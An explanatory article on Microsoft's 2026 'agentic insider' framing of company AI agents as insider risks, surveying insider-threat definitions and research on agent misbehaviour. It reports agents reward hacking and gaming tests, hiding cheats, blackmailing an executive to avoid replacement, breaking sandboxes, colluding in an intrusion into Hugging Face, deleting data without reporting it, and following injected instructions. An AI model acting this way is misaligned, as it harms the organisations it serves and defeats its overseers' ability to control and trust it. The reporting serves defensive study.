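# Microsoft's "agentic insider": treating company AI agents as insider risks

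## What Microsoft said in October 2026, and who said it

In October 2026 Microsoft told businesses to treat the AI agents they deploy as insider risks, meaning actors that can do harm with their legitimate access to a company's systems. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, made the general case on 10 October in an essay on his personal website, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). Nine days later Hayete Gallot, the executive vice president who runs Microsoft Security, named the risk the "agentic insider". On the same day Microsoft extended Project Perception, a security system it had introduced in July to defend against outside attackers, to watch customers' own agents as well. Microsoft still asked customers to prepare for outside attackers who use AI.

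### Agents, accounts and permissions

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a task over many steps, using tools, data and accounts. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent carries out the steps itself. Microsoft's own research found that 80% of Fortune 500 companies already use agents in daily operations, ITPro reported in *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many agents each company runs or how much those agents are allowed to do.

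An agent that pays suppliers' invoices needs access to several systems. It has to open the mailbox where the invoices arrive, read the purchasing records to compare each invoice with its order, and look up the supplier's bank details, which may be in another database. To enter the payment, it also needs permission to change records in the accounting system. The company has a good reason to grant each of these permissions, because the agent can't finish the job without it. The same permissions also allow the agent to pay the wrong supplier, or pay the right one twice, even if nobody has broken into the company's systems.

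Such a payment could go wrong in several ways. The model might misread a figure, or skip a check that slows it down if told to clear the backlog by Friday. A fraudster might also steer the agent by hiding instructions in the text of an invoice, making it a compromised agent. Generous permissions make each of these problems worse. If the finance department gave the agent a manager's full account because that was quicker to set up than a narrow one, a mistake over one invoice could spread to payroll. An old security rule against this, called least privilege, is to give an actor only the access its present task needs. Riley (2026) reports that companies often break this rule with their agents, in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, written for the trade site SiliconANGLE.

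Microsoft describes the general problem in a blog post about the ten main risks of autonomous AI applications, as listed by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an online security community. The company says an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, because its boundaries are unclear, its permissions are too broad or its use of tools is too loosely governed.

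The company that runs the invoice agent usually gets the model inside it from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic rather than training its own. It often chooses a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time. The model does the reasoning, while the company supplies the accounts and permissions. Of the Microsoft executives, Nadella wrote mainly about models and Gallot wrote about both models and agents, but reports of their remarks have not always distinguished models from agents.

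### Project Perception in July

Gallot rejoined Microsoft from Google in February 2026, as noted by Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company. Project Perception was the first major security product of her tenure. She is responsible for identity, threat protection, compliance and data security.

She introduced the system on 27 July in Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026), where she focused on the danger from attackers. She argued that AI lets them write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) faster and run larger campaigns, and that the cost of attacking is falling while the amount defenders must protect keeps growing. She proposed using AI to "defend against AI". David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI security, made the same point more bluntly when he told the launch audience that it takes agents to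 fight agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*.

Project Perception is itself a set of AI agents, which Microsoft divides into three teams. Red agents look for ways into a company's systems before an attacker finds them. Blue agents investigate those findings and judge which are real risks. Green agents fix the problems and strengthen the defences. For instance, a red agent might find that a forgotten server offers a route to the payroll database, a blue agent would work out whether an intruder could use that route, and a green agent would close it. Security teams had long used red for those who play the attacker and blue for those who defend.

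The system's first use shows that it was largely meant to keep intruders out. Microsoft added its new model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to MDASH, its existing team of agents for finding software vulnerabilities. It reported that the combination scored 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, at almost half the cost of the MDASH version then on the market. This is an "any-crash" score, which counts any input that crashes the program as a success, whichever flaw causes the crash. Microsoft followed with a public preview inside its Defender security product on 3 August, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*.

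Gallot promised that people would stay "firmly in control", but how they would do so was less clear. Microsoft's security agents act through what the company calls actuators, mechanisms that turn an agent's decision into a change in a customer's systems. Directions on Microsoft remarked that officials gave no specifics about how these would work. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* raised questions about permissions, oversight and auditability, since agents that can repair a company's defences need wide authority over them. In October Microsoft put much the same questions to its customers about all their other agents.

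Microsoft had touched on the subject before. In November 2025 it advised people to switch on Windows 11's agent features only if they understood the security implications. In June 2026, around its Build developer conference, it extended Agent 365, its product for observing and governing a company's agents, from cloud agents to those on local machines. Vasu Jakkal, a senior security executive at Microsoft, said in CRN's *Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026) that the company had protected humans "for eons" and now needed to extend the same protection to agents. So the idea of applying to agents the security measures companies use for people predates October. Nadella and Gallot added a plain statement that the customer's own AI is a source of danger, even when the customer chose and deployed it.

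### Nadella's essay of 10 October

Nadella began by saying that for decades engineers could trace what a program did to a particular path in its code. They can't do this with frontier models, because nobody knows how to attribute a given output to particular training data or to particular weights (the numbers in a model that are set during training). Companies nevertheless give these models access to their most sensitive data and let them take critical actions. The "Super Intelligence" in his title refers to these present-day models, which he described as already in use at businesses.

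Nadella concluded from this that companies cannot outsource responsibility for what AI does on their behalf. "A model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility," he said. An assurance here is any statement, test result or commitment from the provider that its model is safe to use, and "us" means the organisations that deploy AI. Microsoft deploys AI and, as the maker of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, also provides a model, so the sentence applies to it in both roles.

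Nadella used the phrase "insider risks" in a proposal about system design. He had set aside "the hard problem of alignment", which is getting a model to pursue what people actually want from it, and asked what engineers could do in the meantime. His answer was to build systems that contain the model, and he described treating frontier models "like insider risks" as "a way to build such a system". He included both closed models, whose weights the provider keeps to itself, and open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own machines, so a company does not avoid the problem by switching from one kind to the other.

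Nadella wrote that models are not necessarily malicious, but that any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and the design has to allow for both. He added that businesses have learned over decades how to handle "powerful actors inside the enterprise" by establishing who the actor is, limiting its privileges, logging what it does and setting boundaries around it. He did not say that an AI model is like a member of staff, and the word "employee" does not occur in the essay, so an objection to that comparison is not by itself an objection to his argument. Readers may well think of staff anyway, and Jakkal had openly made the comparison with people in June.

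He wrote, "If it can't be observed, it can't be trusted!", and closed by saying that the most trustworthy system is the one that lets its users "trust the model the least". These remarks are the closest he came to writing that models cannot be trusted, but both are about how to build the system around a model, and neither is about how trustworthy any particular model is.

The essay names no Microsoft product. Riley presented it as the thinking behind the controls that Microsoft released nine days later, which is a fair reading given the dates and the shared vocabulary. But the argument does not depend on those products, since a company could accept all of it and buy controls from another vendor or write its own.

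### The two posts of 19 October

Microsoft published two posts on 19 October. Gallot made the argument in a post on the corporate blog. Nadim Abdo, corporate vice president for identity and network access, announced the products on the company's security blog in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026). Abdo's field is the accounts and permissions that agents use.

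"Agentic insider" is Gallot's phrase. Her most widely repeated statement was that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*. She said this was because the models pursue results without regard to "organizational norms or judgment". "Regardless of their origin" includes American and Chinese models, as well as any frontier model that Microsoft itself might build.

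She wrote separately that agents are unpredictable, adapt as circumstances change and will "collaborate and collude" with one another to reach their objectives, all "without needing to be compromised". This goes further than Nadella, who named two ways for a model to cause harm, by mistake and after someone has compromised it. Gallot described agents that work together towards a goal in ways their owner never intended, with no attacker or simple error involved. In the invoice example, Nadella's description covers the misread figure and the fraudster's hidden instructions. Gallot's also covers an agent that gets a second agent to approve the payment when the approval step is in its way.

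Within days, headlines blurred who had said what. *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented Gallot's sentence as an admission by the whole company, and Windows Central's headline applied the phrase to agents instead of models.

Abdo's post was about new features in Project Perception and in Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription for businesses that includes Agent 365. As Bishop (2026) summarized it in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, the software assesses the risk of each agent and can then stop it from making changes, call in a person or shut it down. Project Perception also gained a new team, the Guardian Agents, which, together with the blue and green teams from July, supervise a company's other agents.

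Microsoft did not withdraw anything it had said in July. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*, gives the fullest account of how Microsoft related external attacks to the risk from a company's own agents. Microsoft described a new category of internal risk "alongside external attacks" and complained that discussion of AI safety had focused on hostile outsiders and paid less attention to the AI already at work inside companies. It argued that a business should not assume an agent is trustworthy merely because the business itself introduced it. A single event can involve both dangers. A fraudster who plants instructions in an invoice is an outside attacker, perhaps one who used AI to write them, but the company's own agent makes the payment, using the company's permissions.

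Microsoft kept using the phrase after the launch. On 12 November, its *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026) invited customers to sessions on "agentic insiders" at Ignite, the company's conference in San Francisco the following week. It described agents that write code and process expenses as "a new kind of insider" and warned that agents can make mistakes and that others can manipulate or compromise them, at machine speed. This is close to Nadella's wording of 10 October but leaves out Gallot's colluding agents.

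## What makes an AI agent an insider

Microsoft borrowed the word "insider" from a long-established branch of security work, where it has a broader meaning than most readers would expect. The field's official definitions, though, were written with humans in mind.

### The official definitions

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives a general definition in *Defining Insider Threats*: an insider is "any person who has or had authorized access to or knowledge ..." an organisation's resources. An insider threat is the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to harm the organisation, through malice, complacency or accident. The *insider threat* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, is similar and covers an insider who uses authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. The U.S. Department of Commerce defines "insider risk"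 in nearly identical terms, so official usage does not clearly distinguish an insider threat from an insider risk.

None of these definitions requires a motive. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, which researches insider threats, widened its definition in 2017 to include unintentional harm, according to McDaniel's *AI Insider Threat* (2026). *Decoding Insider Threat*, from the security training organisation SANS, observes that most people still think of an insider threat as a trusted individual who does harm on purpose. The broader definition is more useful to a company because most losses are mundane. Carl Windsor, security chief at the vendor Fortinet, made this point in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), giving the example of a sensitive file emailed to the wrong address.

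These definitions describe insiders as people. CISA's begins with "any person", and Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) refers to "an individual". McDaniel, who works for the security vendor GitGuardian, therefore goes too far in concluding that an AI agent with trusted access already qualifies as an insider under them. The reasoning behind the definitions still applies to software, since the damage from a wrong payment depends on what the payer could access, whatever the reason for paying.

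In September 2026, CISA revised its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reported that the new material on AI covers AI used "to manipulate or deceive", but SecureWorld pointed out that the guide leaves out the risk from AI systems themselves.

Mostly practitioners and vendors have extended the word "insider" to AI agents, and they began before Microsoft did. Schuett (2026) made the case in August in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*. Camille Stewart Gloster titled her book on AI agents *The Insider You Built* and discussed it in a Brookings podcast, *Addressing 'insider' AI agents with Camille Stewart Gloster*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports that the security vendor Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers and found insider risk from AI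 agents at 95% of their companies. That figure is better evidence that the idea has spread than of how much harm agents have done.

### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

Security practitioners commonly sort insider incidents by whether the insider was malicious, careless or compromised, as Morey Haber of the identity-security company BeyondTrust did for SecureWorld. A malicious insider might copy the customer list before leaving for a competitor, while a careless one might lose a memory stick. A compromised insider is typically an employee whose password a criminal has obtained, and Haber noted that many ransomware attacks now start this way. CISA's list splits unintentional threats into negligence and accidents and has no separate category for compromise, so an employee opening an infected attachment counts as an accident.

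Gallot's colluding agents are hard to classify. When the invoice agent gets a second agent to approve a payment, no attacker is involved, so it isn't compromised. CISA ties intentional threats to personal gain or a personal grievance, and neither explains an attempt to clear a backlog of invoices. Although Gallot says the agents "collude", they don't meet CISA's definition of a collusive threat, a form of malice in which an insider works with someone outside the organisation. Both agents belong to the same company.

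Carelessness is the closest human parallel. CISA describes negligent insiders as people who generally know the security policies and choose to ignore them. An employee might prop open a secure door because deliveries are late, and an agent that gets round an approval because payments are late looks similar. But an employee's carelessness is usually a lapse that more attention to the job would cure, whereas more effort could make the agent's behaviour worse, because the harder it pursues the goal of paying every invoice by Friday, the more likely it is to look for a way past the approval.

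The definition of an insider threat can cover this case because "unwittingly" is broad enough, but a fourth kind still helps a company decide how to respond. A security team that treats the invoice agent's payment as a compromise will reset passwords and search for an intruder who doesn't exist. If it treats the payment as a careless mistake, it may reverse that one payment and leave the agent with the same goal and the same way around the approval. The team would do better to change the goal or require an approval that no agent can supply.

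*AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) argues the opposing view, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. This is often right. If the finance department gives an agent a manager's full account, the excess access was a problem before the agent arrived. But inherited access doesn't fully explain the risk from the two invoice agents. One may have permission only to enter payments and the other only to approve them, which is all each needs. The company separated those jobs so that one would check the other, and the agents can defeat that purpose even if neither has excess permissions.

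### Attackers, unapproved agents and faulty programs

An outside attacker who uses AI starts without authorised access and uses the AI to get it. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password is still an outsider, but is harder to recognise as one because the company's records show a legitimate user. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice, human error and a compromised account apart in that situation.

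A compromised agent, by contrast, is an insider, because the attacker works through access that the company gave the agent. Microsoft's Ignite announcement in November used "agentic insider" for mistaken, manipulated and compromised agents alike, although Gallot emphasizes agents that nobody has compromised.

It is less clear whether an unapproved agent is an insider. A developer might install a coding agent on a work laptop and sign it in with her own account. The company has authorised her but doesn't know about the agent. Under a literal reading of CISA's definition, she is the insider, and a negligent one if she knew the company's rules forbade such tools. Yet the agent can access whatever she can, and may be able to access more because, as McDaniel warns, agents can also use credentials they find in files and logs.

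For practical purposes the agent is inside the company, and Microsoft treats it as an insider. Microsoft's discovery tools now recognise 60 types of agent on employees' machines, 35 of them added in October, and Riley reports that it is extending its identity system to unknown agents that its sensors find. According to Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* report, this is needed because agents are spreading faster than some companies can see them.

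An employee who pastes confidential text into a chatbot presents a different problem, because the insider is the employee. SecureWorld cites the case of CISA's acting director, who uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules. The chatbot had no access to the agency's systems and received only what a person gave it.

A workable definition of an agentic insider needs both legitimate access and some latitude in using it. Access alone is too broad a test, because it would include a payroll script with a rounding error, which has legitimate access and can do real harm but has no motive. Booth might accept that, since he counts "machine accounts" as well as AI agents, but most engineers would call the script's problem a bug. The script takes the same steps every month, and once somebody finds the faulty line they can correct it.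 An agent has some choice over how to use its permissions, and can combine them in ways its owner never considered.

### Four cases at the boundary

A coding agent might have to get a database update running before a release. If the update keeps failing because of old records, the agent might delete the live database, run the update on an empty one and mark the task as done. This would be a fairly clear example of Gallot's agentic insider, because there is no attacker and the deletion served the task. If the agent had mistaken the live database for a test copy, the same deletion would be an accident. The damage would be identical in both cases, so the company would need a record of the agent's preceding steps to tell them apart.

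The agent can still be considered an insider if it lacked permission to delete the database and used an administrator's key that it found in a file, though someone could argue that it stopped being one when it exceeded its authority. Security practitioners still treat people who exceed their authority as insiders. An older Carnegie Mellon definition of the malicious insider, quoted by SANS, included those who "exceeded or misused" their access. The agent also found the key only because it was already working inside the company's systems.

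In a second case, an assistant with access to an employee's mailbox reads a message from a stranger. The message contains hidden instructions to forward the latest contracts to an outside address, and the assistant follows them. As with the fraudster's invoice, an outsider used an insider to cause harm. CISA's list counts the human equivalent, an employee who falls for a phishing email, as an accident. The company has to filter what reaches the mailbox and also limit where the assistant can send things.

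An agent can also be an insider at one company and an intruder at another. This happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident prompted Schuett's article.

Official definitions differ on whether such an event counts as an insider risk for the first company. CISA's general definition covers harm to the insider's own organisation. One definition in NIST's glossary, from its main catalogue of security controls, also includes harm to "other organizations". This NIST definition is better for AI agents because the company running the agent can limit it before an attack, while the victim can only defend itself once the attack begins.

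The last case is an agent that a supplier runs. For example, a payroll firm might use its own agent to update records in a customer's personnel system. This fits well with CISA's category of third-party threats, which come from contractors or vendors who aren't formal members of the organisation but have some access to its systems. The agent is an insider at both firms, and neither fully controls it. The customer can cut off the agent's access but can't rewrite its instructions, while the supplier can rewrite them but may not see everything the agent does in the customer's system. If the contract doesn't specify who must watch the agent and who can stop it, each firm may assume the other is responsible.

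### From "double agents" to "agentic insiders"

Microsoft adopted the term "insider" for AI agents in stages. Its post *Beware of double agents*, published on 5 November 2025, warned that agents could strengthen or weaken a company's security. The post's advice was broader than its title, which suggests agents secretly working for an enemy. It told companies not to trust their agents blindly, to monitor everything, and to apply least privilege to agents as they would to employee accounts, software and devices. Microsoft did not allow agents to operate in its own environment where it could not monitor them.

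The November 2025 post organised this advice under two headings, containment and alignment, which it credited to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Nadella's October 2026 essay used the same division, and much of its substance was already in the post.

Vasu Jakkal repeated the phrase at the Ignite conference on 18 November 2025, where she listed questions that technology leaders were asking about agents, including how to "ensure they are not double agents" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft issued a caution about Windows 11's agent features the same month, according to Windows Central, but didn't class the agent as an insider in that caution.

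In 2026, agents were increasingly compared to staff. In *Your AI agents are now employees*, a May guest post on Microsoft's security community blog, Cornelissen (2026) complained that most organisations had been bringing in agents the way they bring in software tools. Jakkal's remark about extending human protections to agents followed in June, and Nadella's "insider risks" and Gallot's "agentic insider" came in October.

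The change from "double agent" to "insider" matters because an insider can cause harm without working for an enemy. A company therefore has to consider what its agent might do on its own, as well as whether somebody has turned it against the company. By November 2026 Microsoft had included this idea in its conference programme, with an Ignite session titled "AI agents: access granted. Trust not included".

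### What changes when a risk moves inside

A security team can assume that an outside attacker has no legitimate reason to be on the network, so blocking is nearly always the right response. But blocking the invoice agent also stops the invoices. Microsoft told its Ignite audience that the answer "isn't blanket blocking or unrestricted access". A company using such an agent has to let it work while assuming that any action it takes might be wrong.

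To catch insiders, a company needs a record of successful actions as well as failed ones. Against outsiders, it watches mainly for failed logins, malicious files and unfamiliar connections, but an insider's harmful act is often a permitted one, such as a payment that the accounting system accepts. Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training company Hoxhunt, described the difficulty to SecureWorld as looking for "needles in boxes of needles". The agent also needs its own identity. If it deletes a database while working through a developer's account, the log will record the deletion under the developer's name.

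Lagonsin reports that Microsoft also wants the record to help security teams review, after an incident, why the risk emerged and what to change, and that it wants future controls to check whether an action matches the intent of the task. For the deleted database, that would mean comparing the deletion with the instruction to get an update running, which a list of permitted commands wouldn't be enough to do.

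Deciding who is responsible for the risk is harder. A security operations team can handle most outside attacks alone, but insider programmes usually involve more people. Aviv Nahum, who runs the insider-risk company Above Security, argued in SecureWorld that security, human resources, legal and the business have to share the work. Human resources has little to contribute when the insider is an agent that handles invoices. The finance department knows what the agent is supposed to do, the technology department can change its permissions, and the security team sees the alerts. Microsoft advises companies to start with an inventory of their agents to help establish who owns each one, because customers often don't know which agents they have.

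Without a named owner, the problem will likely become the chief information security officer's responsibility. Pogorelec reports that the officers in the Trellix survey worried about their own liability, and that detection and response took 15 hours on average. An invoice agent could make many payments in that time.

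## The argument that frontier models cannot be trusted

Gallot's statement that frontier models "cannot be trusted" comes at the end of an argument. Lagonsin reports what she said about training, adaptation and collusion, and Riley adds the point about access. The steps are:

1. Providers train frontier models to achieve results, and not to exercise an organisation's judgement.
2. Agents built on these models adapt as circumstances change and may act in ways nobody intended.
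3. Agents can collude with one another even when no attacker has compromised them.
4. Many agents hold more access than they need.
5. A company should therefore not trust an agent merely because the company itself brought it in.

Windows Central noted that Gallot does not claim the models are malicious. The conclusion in the list is also milder than the sentence in the headlines. A company can accept that conclusion and still expect its agent to behave well almost every time.

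### Training for results

Providers train frontier models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. If the model finds a way to get the reward without doing the work, training reinforces that behavior too. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, an invoice agent scored on how quickly it empties its queue could mark difficult invoices as paid.

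OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from the company's own training. An agent that was supposed to recreate a software package got hold of the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, the agent had first questioned whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files or grading code became more common over one training run, and that the training reinforced them.

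The habit persists after training. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute defined cheating as trying to reach the goal by leaving the scope of the task or breaking the rules of the test. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute and set off a security alarm.

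The best objection is that providers also train models for judgement. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, said in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their makers explicitly train them otherwise. Providers do give models such training, and OpenAI now also rewards them for recognising a broken task and stopping. The UK institute itself concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a provider trains a model, including its alignment training, as well as on how capable the model is.

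Gallot's first premise is too sweeping as a description of how providers train models, though it is more defensible as a claim about what a customer can count on. General training in good conduct can teach a model not to falsify records, but it can't teach the model that a particular finance department always phones to confirm a new supplier's bank details before paying.

### Acting in ways nobody intended

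Anthropic published an early demonstration, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models from several providers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them send emails on their own. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the company's email that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Nobody had told the models to blackmail him, and there was no attacker. The study's subtitle called such models potential "insider threats" more than a year before Gallot's post.

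The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. They had put the threat and the means of blackmail close together and left the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. But the artificial setting doesn't fully explain the behaviour. The researchers also ran a version in which they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

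Those models are now old, and training has since improved. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that teaching older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. They also found that training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A provider can therefore nearly eliminate a known failure without knowing how the model will behave in a situation nobody has thought to test.

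Anthropic's results from November 2026 show a similar but incomplete improvement. The company ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain a model's actions. The new Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

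One could object that companies use agents because they can adapt. If the supplier's portal is down, a good invoice agent looks for the purchase order somewhere else. An agent that looks for a way around a slow approval is using the same ability. So knowing that agents adapt doesn't help a company much in deciding whether to trust them. The company needs to know how often they adapt in ways it would forbid, and how much damage they do when they do so.

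### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it applies to its products, because it wanted to see what the models could do. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some of these were impossible.

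Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered one another in the process. OpenAI gave researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research six days on its premises to study what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others.

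The agents were trying to get a better test score. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI later established that its version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their score.

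More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway because they expected it to help the group. One agent stopped when it noted that its next step was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused, and one wrote in its reasoning, "Clearly unethical. We won't." Copies of the same model behaved differently in the same situation, so it is hard to judge from a few runs whether a model is trustworthy.

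Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The disclosure reported that an autonomous agent system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the matter to the police. To reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face first tried commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack code, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines.

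By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later. One of its teams had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant.

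OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible, paused some of its training and isolated its sandboxes more tightly. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' chain of thought during tests. Staff are expected to halt the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue. He asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions and for $100 million of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

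OpenAI first treated the episode as a security problem. Its later explanation, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, was that models were "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This is close to what Gallot describes, since nobody had compromised the agents.

Still, the conditions were very different from those in an ordinary business. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, had given some of them impossible tasks and had removed many of the usual safeguards. The model that led the attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such evaluations. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt (its standing instructions) and normal harness (the software that passes a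 model its inputs and carries out its actions).

The objection makes the incident a weaker forecast of what an invoice agent will do, but the concern remains because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI does offer to customers, also took part and copied some private data into a public dataset. The hundredfold difference came from what OpenAI had put around the model, so a customer who runs the same model in its own harness can't assume the same protection.

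### Collusion and imitation

The agents at OpenAI divided up work and kept their activity going together, so "collude" is a fair word for what they did. In *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization* (2026), the economist Luis Garicano concluded that aligning agents one at a time does not prevent collusion. One incident can't show what triggered it, and the best evidence on that is a series of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School.

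In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to bypass tests or write code for a particular test's inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

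Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once the record included a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

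Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer judge the submissions, and it approved 1 cheat out of 172. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

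Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the same networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always persist.

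A company that tests an agent alone can therefore miss how it will behave alongside other agents. If several invoice agents share a log, and the log shows that one of them skipped a check and the payment still went through, the others may treat skipping the check as normal.

However, Vaid measured something closer to imitation than to collusion. The agents made no agreement and hid nothing. They saw that a method worked and that the system had approved it, and many used it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Some agents may have read "accepted" as permission from whoever ran the system, which would make their behaviour a response to conflicting instructions. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning as grounds for copying, which supports this reading.

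Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. So Gallot's premise that agents can collude without an attacker is true of some agents in some conditions. Neither the incident nor the experiments show how often such collusion happens in companies.

### More access than they need

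Gallot's premise about access has the thinnest evidence, because Riley gives no figure for how many agents have too much of it.

Excess access is also a different kind of premise because the company causes it, not the model. A model whose permissions were cut to the minimum would be just as likely to cheat as before. Access determines how much damage a bad action can cause, so spare permissions do no harm unless the agent misbehaves. The argument needs this premise to show that the problem is serious enough to spend money on, but the premise doesn't support the claim that models can't be trusted.

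The agents in the OpenAI incident formally had very little access, but they acquired more. Least privilege limits the harm from an agent that stays within its permissions. With a very capable agent, a company also has to consider how well its systems enforce those permissions.

### "Regardless of their origin"

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from the reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that allow a direct comparison between providers. The test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

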